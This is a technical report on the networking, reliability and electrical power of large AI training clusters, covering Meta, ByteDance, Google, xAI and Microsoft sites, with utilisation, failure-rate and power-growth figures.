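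If eight such streams choose at random among eight routes, the chance that each gets its own route is 0.24%. About half the time, at least three end up on the same route and slow to a third of their normal speed. The other chips in the all-reduce then have to wait for them.

Meta (2024) tried several remedies. It first fixed each route in advance according to the destination. This worked only if a job filled whole racks and no link failed. When a job used just one of the two servers in a rack, the uneven load slowed training by more than 30%. Meta then doubled uplink capacity, which was effective but expensive. It later returned to near-random routing with more streams, which improved all-reduce performance by up to 40%.

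For Llama 3, Meta's software created 16 streams between each pair of GPUs instead of one. If each stream in the example above were split into 16 equal streams, the busiest route would typically carry about a third more than the average.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, solved the problem partly with hardware. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-level Ethernet network for more than 10,000 GPUs, with no oversubscription at any level. Each server link ran at 200 gigabits per second and each uplink at 400, so two streams could share an uplink without slowing down. Each server's eight network cards connected to eight different switches, and the job scheduler put servers that exchanged a lot of data under the same switches.

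ByteDance and Meta took different approaches to congestion control, the software that slows senders down when the network is congested. ByteDance wrote its own version. Meta turned off the standard one in its 400-gigabit clusters and relied on the receiving GPUs to signal when they were ready for more data. Meta reported more than a year of stable performance, but warned that this result may depend on the relative speeds of its chips and network.

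### Google's torus and optical switches

Google joined its TPU v4 chips differently, linking each of the machine's 4,096 chips directly to six neighbours, two in each of three dimensions (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023, *TPU v4*). The grid wraps around to form a torus, so a chip at one edge is also linked to the chip at the opposite edge.

A rack contains a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips connected by electrical cables. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links to the outside, for a total of 96 per cube. The two links at matching positions on opposite faces go to the same optical switch, so the system needs 48 switches. Each switch connects two links from each of 64 cubes.

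Inside a switch, tiny mirrors reflect light from one fibre into another. The mirrors do not read or store the data, so they use little power and can carry faster signals. But they connect each input to only one output, and Google keeps the connections fixed for a whole training job. The optical system accounts for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power.

The torus suits an all-reduce, because each chip can pass partial sums to a neighbour. It is less suitable for an all-to-all, because the most distant chips in the full 16 × 16 × 16 machine are 24 links apart, and data between them has to pass through the chips on the way. Google can shorten some routes by changing the connections between cubes. In measurements, this "twisted" torus raised all-to-all speed by a factor of 1.63 on 128 chips and 1.31 on 256.

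Jouppi and colleagues also simulated a version with groups of eight TPUs joined by InfiniBand. An all-reduce took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but the whole training run might have been only about 10% slower, because communication takes up only part of the time. Google ran the simulation itself and gave the torus links twice the bandwidth of InfiniBand, so the result is weak evidence that a torus is faster in general.

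A clearer advantage of optical switches was that jobs could avoid broken machines. Each server has four TPUs, so a job on 3,072 chips needs 768 servers. If each server works 99% of the time and servers fail independently, a particular set of 768 will all be working only 0.04% of the time. With optical switches, the job can use any 48 of the 64 cubes. The 16 servers in a cube are all working 85% of the time, so at least 48 cubes are available about 99% of the time.

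Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4s and reached 46.2% utilisation. A single TPU v4 machine contains 4,096 chips, so the run had to span at least two machines.

### Meta's comparison of Ethernet and InfiniBand

In 2023, Meta had to choose between Ethernet and InfiniBand for its H100 clusters, and it decided to build one cluster of each kind, both with 24,576 H100s and links of 400 gigabits per second, according to an engineering post (Meta, 2024). It had run Ethernet clusters for four years, but the largest had only 4,000 GPUs. Its InfiniBand clusters had up to 16,000 GPUs but were not closely integrated with its production systems. @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) dates the Ethernet cluster to 2023.

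Neither large cluster performed well at first. Meta measured bandwidth during an all-gather, an exchange in which every chip collects data from all the others. Small clusters reached more than 90% of the expected bandwidth without tuning, while large ones varied between 10% and 90%. After tuning, the large clusters also reached more than 90%.

The engineers made three main changes:

- The job scheduler took the network layout into account, so that the exchanges with the most traffic stayed on the lower levels.
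- Some exchanges used fewer successive steps. A ring of 128 copies needs 254 steps for an all-reduce, but a method that doubles or halves the groups each time needs only 14. At 20 microseconds per step, this cuts the delay from 5 milliseconds to 0.3.
- New routing methods spread the large streams across the available links.

Meta said that the two clusters then gave equivalent performance on large training jobs. It trained the largest Llama 3 model on Ethernet and smaller ones on InfiniBand, and it did not publish utilisation for the same model on both. It also designed the Ethernet network to be built quickly and the InfiniBand network to provide full capacity between all GPUs. The result shows that Ethernet can support training on 16,000 GPUs, but not that the two technologies perform equally well for the same cost or effort.

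### Measured utilisation

ByteDance's measurements are the most detailed for this period. Jiang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model on A100-generation GPUs and compared their MegaScale software with Megatron-LM, the open-source software they had built it on.

| GPUs | Tokens per batch, millions | Megatron-LM utilisation | MegaScale utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.6 | 53.0% | 65.3% |
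| 1,024 | 1.6 | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| 3,072 | 12.6 | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| 12,288 | 12.6 | 41.2% | 55.2% |

For a fixed batch size, utilisation falls as the number of GPUs rises. When the number of GPUs quadrupled from 3,072 to 12,288, MegaScale processed 3.7 times as many tokens per second and Megatron-LM 3.4 times as many. With 12,288 GPUs, MegaScale could process 300 billion tokens, the amount used to train GPT-3, in 1.75 days.

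The network does not explain the whole difference between the two programs, since MegaScale was already well ahead on 256 GPUs. ByteDance had also rewritten slow operations and changed the model. Its version of the model calculates two parts of each layer at the same time and limits how far back each token can attend. Jiang and colleagues found no loss of quality from these changes, but a developer who kept the standard design could not expect the full gain.

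They also found that the same job's speed varied between runs. About 0.5% of the servers were unusually slow, and every other server in a job had to wait for them. A job on 32 randomly chosen servers would avoid all the slow ones 85% of the time, but a job on 1,536 servers, enough for 12,288 GPUs, would almost never avoid them all. Removing the slow servers made the best speeds consistent between runs.

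A newer chip can do more useful work than an older one at lower utilisation, so figures from different chips need to be compared with care. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, ran the same training job on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. With the work split in the best way for each chip, utilisation was 60% on the A100s and 41% on the H100s. The H100s still did about 2.2 times as much useful work per second. Their utilisation was lower because their arithmetic speed had improved more than their connections.

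| Model | Chips | Utilisation | Useful trillion FLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 2,048 A100 | 48% | 148 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 127 |
| MegaScale test model, 175 billion | 12,288 of the A100's generation | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 H100 | 43% | 430 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 16,384 H100 | 41% | 400 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion, long sequences | 16,384 H100 | 38% | 380 |

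Meta's lower percentages are therefore not evidence that its software was worse than ByteDance's. They are close to what Fernandez and colleagues measured on H100s with a much smaller model.

### Diminishing returns from more chips

Fernandez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, also tested how the training speed of a 7-billion-parameter model changed with the number of H100s. They kept the work per GPU constant and relied on sharding. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, the speed of each GPU fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many GPUs processed tokens only about ten times as fast. Average power per GPU fell by only 6%, so each token took about 50% more energy.

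The cause was the time the GPUs needed to fetch slices of the model from one another. The amount of calculation per GPU stayed the same, but the exchanges took longer as more GPUs took part. Above 128 GPUs, the software could no longer overlap all of this communication with calculation.

The researchers avoided much of this loss by also splitting each layer across a few GPUs, which raised speed on 2,048 GPUs by 53%. If that gain applies to the same baseline, speed per GPU returns to about 96% of its level at 128. The results are a strong argument against using sharding alone on a large cluster, but they do not show that every method loses a third of its speed.

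In another experiment, the batch stayed at 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens while the number of GPUs rose from 16 to 256. Utilisation fell from 40% to less than 15%, even with the best split found. At 256 GPUs, each GPU had an average of only 512 tokens per step. Llama 3's largest run had about 1,000 tokens per GPU, but its model had 58 times as many parameters, so each GPU did more than 100 times as much calculation between updates. The smaller model reached diminishing returns with far fewer GPUs.

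### Results from 2025 and 2026

Fewer comparable figures exist for newer runs. Ceramic AI gives a speed of 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a sparse Meta model with about 290 billion active parameters, and uses a cluster of 32,000 GPUs in its calculations. On H100s, that speed would be 39% of the 16-bit peak, almost the same as for Llama 3 on half as many GPUs, but only 20% of the available peak if Meta used 8-bit arithmetic. The figure is less reliable than those in the table because it comes from a company blog page with some confused wording.

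ByteDance has continued to train at a similar scale. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on ByteScale, a system for training with sequences of about two million tokens on more than 12,000 GPUs. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs, but the company has not published the training compute, so outsiders cannot calculate its utilisation. No public measurement yet shows whether a single job of that size can reach 40%.

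### Why failures become frequent

Most training jobs need every chip, because an all-reduce cannot finish until all the copies have contributed. One broken GPU can therefore stop thousands of others. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and optimiser state. If failures are independent:

average time between failures = chip-hours per failure ÷ number of chips

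The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects reports from several runs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a smaller run, in which the developers trained on 60 nodes and kept four spare.

| Run or cluster | GPUs | Reported interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 |
| LLM360 K2 | 480 | Hardware problems almost every week | About 80,000 |
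| OPT, Meta | 992 | More than 40 in two weeks | Less than 8,300 |
| Acme | More than 1,000 | One every 1–2 days | At least 24,000–48,000 |
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 | 419 unexpected, in 54 days | 51,000 |

The reports count different kinds of failure, so they can't be used to tell whether newer chips are more reliable. But they do show that larger jobs fail more often. K2 and Llama 3 had broadly similar failure rates per GPU, but K2, which used fewer GPUs, had a problem about once a week, while Llama 3 had one every 3.1 hours. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 30 minutes.

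Frequent stops can more than double the length of a run. According to the survey, OPT should have taken about 25 days to train at its measured utilisation, but it took about 57.

In Meta's log for Llama 3, faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 35%. (The printed table gives 30.1%, which does not match its count.) The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. Meta also stopped the job 47 times for planned maintenance and other changes.

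Meta said its older Research SuperCluster was available more than 95% of the time by 2023. This figure is for the cluster as a whole and does not show how often a large job on it would have stopped.

### The cost of checkpoints

Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a failure. Suppose each save pauses training for C seconds, the interval between saves is T, failures occur every M seconds on average, and a restart takes R seconds. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so:

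share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M) + R/M

The loss is lowest when T = √(2CM). For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the weights and optimiser state take up about 5.7 terabytes. Meta's storage could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so a save would take about three seconds. The following example allows five seconds for each save and ten minutes for each restart, with Llama 3's failure rate per GPU:

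| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 5.6 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Time lost to saving | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Time lost to repeated work | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Time lost to restarts | 5.4% | 33% |
| Total | 8% | 40% |

The first total is consistent with Meta's report of more than 90% useful time. On the larger cluster, most of the loss comes from restarts, so saving checkpoints faster would help little. Cutting each restart to one minute would reduce the total loss from 40% to about 11%.

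ByteDance's engineers worked to reduce the time training loses to saving data and to setting up communication between GPUs. Each GPU first copies its data to the server's ordinary memory, which takes a few seconds, and then resumes training while another process moves the copy to permanent storage. The engineers cut the time needed to set up communication between 2,048 GPUs from 1,047 seconds to less than five, and to less than 30 seconds for more than 10,000 GPUs. Their software also tests the servers after a failure and replaces faulty ones. During one run that lasted several weeks, it restarted training more than 100 times.

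*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, kept a job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work for 97% of three months. It also reports 38,236 obvious failures and 5,948 hidden ones over the same period. If all of these had affected that one job, it would have failed every three minutes, so the counts almost certainly include many other jobs. The hidden failures matter because training can continue with wrong results. ByteRobust looks for sudden fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradients, but by then a fault has already affected the model. Developers may have to return to a checkpoint from well before the alarm.

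### From eight fast links to whole racks

Since 2024, Nvidia has sold racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs instead of eight. In its GB300 racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack and 100 to the rest of the cluster. Both speeds are twice those of an H100 node, so NVLink is still nine times as fast as the links to the rest of the cluster.

This helps most with exchanges that developers previously had to keep inside one server. A rack of 72 B200s has 13.8 terabytes of memory. The 16-bit weights and gradients of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take 11.2 terabytes, so one copy of the model could just fit if the optimiser state were spread across other racks. All traffic between its experts could then use the fast links. Fernandez and colleagues expected larger nodes to ease the communication bottleneck, but they did not test any.

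Google's TPU v4 machines had direct links between thousands of chips several years earlier. They used optical switches to extend these links beyond a single rack, because electrical cables do not reach far enough. Jouppi and colleagues put the cost of an optical link at more than ten times that of an electrical one, which helps explain why Nvidia's fastest groups are the size of a rack.

The drawback of larger groups is that a fault in the shared links can put a whole rack out of service. The job then loses 72 chips at once, so operators need more spare capacity or software that can continue with part of a rack.

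### Training across several buildings or sites

A cluster can extend beyond a single rack to several buildings. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by Meta's network engineers, describes a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. The engineers had to deal with congestion, badly managed switch buffers and inconsistent firmware. Google reportedly went further and trained Gemini 1.0 across more than one data centre.

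Training one model across two distant sites can require only about as much bandwidth between them as the network links of a single H100 server can carry. If each site holds half the copies of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, it first adds up its own gradients, then sends the total to the other site. With the 32-bit sums that Meta used, this is 1.6 terabytes in each direction per training step. If the transfer overlaps with the backward pass, which takes roughly four seconds, it needs about 3.2 terabits per second.

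Sparse models need more bandwidth than dense ones because they have more parameters for the same amount of calculation. A sparse model with 2.8 trillion parameters and the same step time would need about 22 terabits per second.

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through optical fibre, so sites 1,000 kilometres apart have a delay of at least 5 milliseconds in each direction. This delay hardly matters if the sites exchange data once in a six-second step. But splitting individual layers between the sites would be impractical, because with 126 layers and four successive exchanges per layer, the delays would add up to 2.5 seconds for each group of tokens that passed through the model.

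Developers can reduce the traffic further by having each site train separately for many steps before combining the results. With one exchange every 100 steps, the sites could spread the transfer over about 400 seconds while training continued, and the smaller model would need only about 32 gigabits per second. Fernandez and colleagues recommend more research on such methods. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

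Epoch AI's figures suggest that developers do not yet need to spread a training run across several sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected that the largest run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have about twice that many, 5 million, when complete by September 2027. If the new sites open late, a developer that wants to train at the projected scale may have to combine several. Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, would have to grow by 70% to hold such a run on its own, and it also serves other companies.

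## Power for the chips and for the site

The largest training clusters of 2022 and 2023 needed tens of megawatts of power. By November 2026 the largest AI site had more than a gigawatt for its computing equipment, and some developers had put gas plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

### From one chip to a whole site

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's data sheet, and an A100 up to 400. The rest of the server needs nearly as much power as the chips. NVIDIA (2023) gives a maximum of 10,200 watts for its server with eight H100s, of which the chips account for 5,600. Processors, ordinary memory, network cards, fans and losses in the power supplies account for the rest. For the A100 server, NVIDIA gives a maximum of 6,500 watts, of which the chips account for 3,200.

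A cluster also needs switches, storage and management machines. In Nvidia's design for 127 H100 servers, the servers can draw 1,295 kilowatts, the switches 118, and the storage and management machines 29. The total, called the IT power, is 1.11 times the power of the servers alone.

Cooling and electrical conversion add to that. Engineers measure them with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Pilz and colleagues estimate an average PUE for AI data centres of 1.14 in 2023 and 1.12 in 2024. The full calculation is:

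site power = number of servers × power per server × 1.11 × PUE

The table applies it to a cluster the size of Meta's complete Research SuperCluster and to one the size of each of Meta's two H100 clusters:

| Power, megawatts | 16,000 A100s (2,000 servers) | 24,576 H100s (3,072 servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 6.4 | 17.2 |
| Complete servers | 13.0 | 31.3 |
| All IT equipment | 14.5 | 34.9 |
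| Whole site | 16.5 | 39.1 |

In the A100 column, switches and storage are assumed to add 11%, as in the H100 design. Over a 90-day run at full power, the A100 site would use 36 gigawatt-hours, 2.6 times as much as the chips alone.

Pilz and colleagues put Meta's H100 cluster at 40 megawatts, almost the same as the result here. The two figures are not independent, because Pilz and colleagues multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover all other IT equipment, a factor they took from Nvidia's H100 specifications. Meta designed its own H100 servers, which may draw somewhat more or less power than Nvidia's.

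The allowance for cooling is less certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a PUE at full capacity of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. With those values, the H100 site would need 42 or 49 megawatts.

A site's power supply has to cover its cluster's peak consumption. Average consumption is lower, but estimates of the gap vary. Pilz and colleagues compared supercomputers for which they had both figures and found that the peak was about 1.5 times the average during a benchmark run. NVIDIA, however, advises customers to expect H100 servers to run continuously at or near their maximum on AI work.

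Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Nvidia asks for at least 4.4 cubic metres of air per minute for each kilowatt, so the H100 cluster would need about 2,600 cubic metres every second, roughly the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. A building can have enough power for all its servers but too little cooling to run them close together. Nvidia recommends four H100 servers per rack, which together draw 40.8 kilowatts. If a room can cool only a quarter of that per rack, the servers need four times as many racks and longer cables. The InfiniBand cable from a server to its first switch can be at most 50 metres long, so weak cooling can also restrict the network.

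The chips' share of the power has since grown. Epoch AI estimates that a complete server needs 1.53 times the power of its chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, compared with 1.82 times for an H100 server. The chips take about 57% of the IT power in the newer systems and 49% in an H100 cluster.

### Why better chips did not reduce demand

More efficient chips reduce a cluster's power only if its performance grows more slowly than its efficiency:

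growth in power = growth in performance ÷ growth in FLOP/s per watt

From 2019 to March 2025, the 16-bit performance of leading clusters grew 2.54-fold a year and their FLOP/s per watt grew 1.34-fold. The ratio of the two implies that power grew 1.9-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues also fitted a trend directly to power and found that it grew 2.0-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.2. The leading system needed 13 megawatts in 2019 and about 300 in 2025.

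The two results are close partly because both depend on the same chip counts. Owners reported the power of only 15% of the systems in the dataset, and Pilz and colleagues calculated the rest from the chips' power ratings. Where both reported and calculated figures exist, they agree well, with a correlation of 0.97.

Meta's new clusters each use more power than its older A100 cluster, even though an H100 server performs about twice as many operations per watt as an A100 server. Meta could have matched its 16,000 A100s with about 5,000 H100s and halved the power. Instead, it bought 24,576 H100s for each new cluster, which gave 4.9 times the performance of the A100 cluster for 2.4 times the power.

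Most of the efficiency gain came from new chips. The estimated PUE of AI data centres fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which cut the total power needed for a given computing load by only 10%. PUE cannot fall below 1, so better cooling can save at most another 9%.

Longer training runs also reduced the power needed, because they spread the same computation over more time. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the Electric Power Research Institute with Epoch AI, found that the peak power of the largest runs grew about 2.1-fold a year over 15 years. Recent growth rates are consistent with this. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and run length 1.4-fold, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improved by roughly 40% a year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.4 for run length, and again for efficiency, gives about 2.1. If runs had stayed the same length, power would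 have had to triple each year. The largest runs already last more than 100 days, and EPRI expects them to lengthen more slowly.

### Project Osmium

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Project Osmium, a site in Iowa used by OpenAI, had 48 megawatts of IT power at the start of 2021, 95 by mid-2023 and 190 by March 2025. It expects such figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the dates within six months, 80% of the time.

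The site predates the AI boom. CircleID (2016) reported that Microsoft planned a data centre of about 1.7 million square feet, costing $1.5–2 billion. Microsoft had opened its first data centre in the area in 2012, and it lists reliable energy among the area's attractions, along with land, skilled workers and a large fibre network. Microsoft therefore already had a site with substantial power when OpenAI needed large clusters.

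Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium* (2026) cites a report that one building held about 25,000 A100s and that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on them. Other outside estimates give the same number of chips for GPT-4, so they may describe the same cluster. By the calculation above, 25,000 A100s need about 23 megawatts of IT power, less than half of what Osmium had in 2021. EPRI gives a similar figure, 22 megawatts, for GPT-4's cluster. If the chip count is right, the site had enough power for that cluster without expanding.

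Epoch AI's data show no site above Osmium's 95 megawatts before 2024. Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, is listed at 81 megawatts and its site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 79. The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it may be missing larger early sites.

### Dominion's warning in 2022

Grid limits had already appeared elsewhere before the release of ChatGPT. In July 2022 Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, told its largest customers that new power in eastern Loudoun County might not arrive until 2026. The county contains much of the world's largest data centre market. According to Route Fifty's *Power struggles in Data Center Alley* (2022), Andy Power, finance chief of the data centre owner Digital Realty, told investors that Dominion could generate enough electricity but did not have enough high-voltage transmission lines to bring it into the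 area.

Dominion confirmed this in a statement quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Ashburn Power Crunch May Cause Delays in Data Center Construction*, saying that growth was accelerating and that the shortage would affect new connections for large customers, but not homes or small businesses. In August, according to Baxtel, a data centre information service, Dominion's chief executive said the long-term solution included two new 500-kilovolt lines.

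Data Center Frontier's *Dominion Resumes New Connections, But Loudoun Faces Lengthy Power Constraints* (2022) reported in September that Dominion was connecting some customers again, but with far less power than those customers had expected. By August 2024, a large new customer could expect to wait four to seven years for a connection, up from three to four, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024).

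The 2022 shortage came from the growth of data centres in general, and there is no sign that it delayed a particular training cluster. But a company that applied for power in 2022, when the A100 was the leading chip, and waited four years for it would have missed two full generations of Nvidia chips.

### What a new site has to obtain

More transmission lines would not help a site if its region had too little generating capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast that the US would add less than 10 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with faster growth only from 2028. At a PUE of 1.2, 10 gigawatts would supply about eight sites the size of the biggest site in November 2026. Solar plants can add more capacity, but their output varies with the time of day and the weather.

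New power plants and data centres need permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator first studies how each one would change the flow of electricity and which lines or substations would need upgrades. Applications have arrived faster than operators can study them. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the median wait to connect a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months. It concludes that the US is short of grid connections rather than energy.

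A connected site also needs transformers, which reduce the voltage of the transmission lines in stages to a level that servers can use. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, so a site can have an approved connection and finished buildings and still be waiting for them. A developer that generates its own power avoids some of the grid work but still needs transformers and switchgear.

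Power plants need permits as well, mainly because of air pollution. EPRI cites a June 2025 news report that xAI faced a lawsuit for running more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in Memphis without permits. Pilz and colleagues also list permits, equipment supply and local opposition among the likely difficulties for sites of several gigawatts.

### Demand that swings within seconds

Training puts an unusual load on the grid because thousands of chips start and stop work together. They draw close to their maximum power during matrix multiplications and much less while they wait for an all-reduce or a checkpoint. If each of the 16,384 H100s in Meta's largest Llama 3 run dropped from 700 to 200 watts, demand would fall by about 8 megawatts almost at once. The Llama 3 paper describes instant changes on the order of tens of megawatts across the data centre, caused by checkpoints, exchanges between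 chips, and the start or end of a whole job.

Failures, which stopped Meta's run almost eight times a day, have the same effect.

A grid must constantly match supply to demand. A large grid can absorb a change of a few megawatts, although the voltage on nearby lines may shift. Bigger sites are harder to handle. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. If its chips took 57% of that, all worked on one job and halved their power together, demand would fall by about 270 megawatts. Colossus 2 serves several companies, so the swings from their jobs should partly cancel out. A site that runs on its own generators has more trouble with such swings because it has no large grid to absorb them.

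Operators can smooth demand with software that starts jobs gradually or gives waiting chips meaningless calculations, but both methods waste electricity. Batteries and capacitors waste less. Covering a gap of 270 megawatts for six seconds (about one training step in Meta's run) takes only 450 kilowatt-hours, about what 15 American homes use in a day. But a battery has to deliver that energy within those six seconds, so its maximum power matters more than its capacity.

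### The single-site record since 2024

The record for IT power at one site doubled about every ten months between August 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a 2.3-fold increase per year, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 2.7. The last row of the table shows a record that came after this analysis:

| Date | Site and owner | IT power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Google | 237 |
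| February 2025 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 278 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 946 |
| By November 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 |

The trend is based on six records, three of them from one site. When Epoch AI simulated likely errors, the middle 90% of results had power growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9 a year. The newest record was somewhat below the trend. From the first row of the table to the last, power grew about 1.9-fold a year, doubling in a little over a year.

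Computing power grew 3.3-fold a year over nearly the same period, while IT power grew 2.3-fold a year. Computing power per watt therefore rose about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run figure of 40%. The site with the most power does not necessarily have the most computing power. In March 2026 New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, needed about 1,320 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needed about 850 in June.

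These figures are lower than those in many announcements, which often include cooling or describe a site's planned final size. They also show how much power a site can supply to its equipment, not how much the equipment uses at a given time.

### How sites got power so quickly

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was the first to show how fast a developer could work around the grid. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the company brought 140 megawatts into service in Memphis in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 35 megawatts of IT power on 11 August 2024, 139 megawatts three weeks later and 278 megawatts in February 2025. In 2025 EPRI reported that the site was expected to draw 300 megawatts from the grid by that autumn and was using gas generators in the meantime. EPRI also cited a report that Tesla batteries backed up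 the cluster.

With this approach, a developer can use its first chips while the utility builds the rest of the connection. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, also opened building by building. It had 105 megawatts of IT power in September 2025 and 824 by November 2026. Oracle, the site's owner, has described the 350-megawatt gas plant beside it as a backup. When the site runs at full capacity, more than half of its electricity has to come from other sources.

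Microsoft's neighbouring project will rely more on gas. Fortune (2026) reported that the developer, Crusoe, planned a 900-megawatt plant for two new buildings, which would bring the whole Abilene development to 2.1 gigawatts.

Batteries cannot replace a power plant in the same way. Running Colossus 2 at full IT power for four hours would take about 3,800 megawatt-hours, more than 8,000 times the energy needed to smooth the six-second drop described above. Ostrovsky notes that storage systems currently run out after a few hours. They can move solar power into the evening or cover a short peak, but a training run lasts for months.

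Data centres could also get connections sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is busiest. Utilities have to build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their capacity is unused the rest of the time. Mother Jones (2025) reported on a Duke University study which estimated that cutting yearly electricity use by 0.5% would make room for nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand. Each cut would last less than three hours on average, and operators would know about it in advance. Ostrovsky gives 76 gigawatts for a cut of 0.25%.

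A cut of that size is small for a training run. A quarter of a percent of a year is 22 hours at full power, while Meta's Llama 3 cluster lost up to 10% of its time to stoppages, which would be 876 hours in a year. Flexible demand frees generating capacity across a region, but it may do little for a local shortage of power lines like the one in Loudoun County. It also requires software that can slow a job without losing work, and a contract with the utility. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already do this if it were easy, and SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to be the more common solution.

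### The costs of fast power

According to Ostrovsky, xAI's turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Nonrenewable energy supplied about 60% of data centres' electricity in 2020 and 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the US grid as a whole.

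The effect of data centres on electricity prices is less clear. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some analysts blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead, and prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres. From 2020 to 2025, states with a high concentration of data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price rises than the national average. New demand can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs, but it can raise them where utilities have to build new capacity.

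A gas plant costs the developer much less than the chips it powers. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a gas plant for a one-gigawatt site at about $3.5 billion, and the building and chips at about $30 billion, of which the chips make up roughly $20 billion. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, each year without power costs $4 billion, more than the price of the gas plant.

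Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running a cluster. In the 39-megawatt example, each H100 accounts for about 1.6 kilowatts of the site's power. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the top of the range of inflation-adjusted average US prices since 2000, that power costs 32 cents an hour. Renting an H100 cost about $3.50 an hour in September 2024, so doubling the electricity price would have added less than 10% to that cost.

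### Whether power is the main limit

Pilz and colleagues concluded in 2025 that power would probably become the main constraint on the largest clusters. They thought chip production and investment could keep growing fast enough until 2030, but that a single site would struggle to get the 9 gigawatts the trend implied. The waits for connections in Virginia and the forecast of little new gas capacity before 2028 support this conclusion. The turbines in Memphis do too, because a developer with enough grid power would have had little reason to install them so quickly.

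Others say that money can solve most of the problem. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 essay that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think, and Ostrovsky makes a similar case. Developers that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even at a high price. US generation had barely grown for decades, but demand had barely grown either, so the lack of growth does not show that the industry can't build more.

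Developments since early 2025 favour the second view so far. Pilz and colleagues knew of no campus above one gigawatt at that time, and New Carlisle passed that level in IT power alone less than two years later. The power record grew at least as fast after mid-2024 as leading clusters had in the previous five years, although each doubling required far more new supply. If power had been a hard limit, growth should have slowed. The memory shortage also limited the supply of chips, so extra electricity alone would not have brought many more accelerators into use.

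Some developers found enough power, but the record doesn't show how much larger their sites would have been with faster grid connections, or how many projects moved or failed for lack of them. Companies do not publish how long their finished chips sit unused before they get power, which would be the most direct evidence. On-site gas power may become harder to obtain as more developers order turbines from the same few manufacturers.

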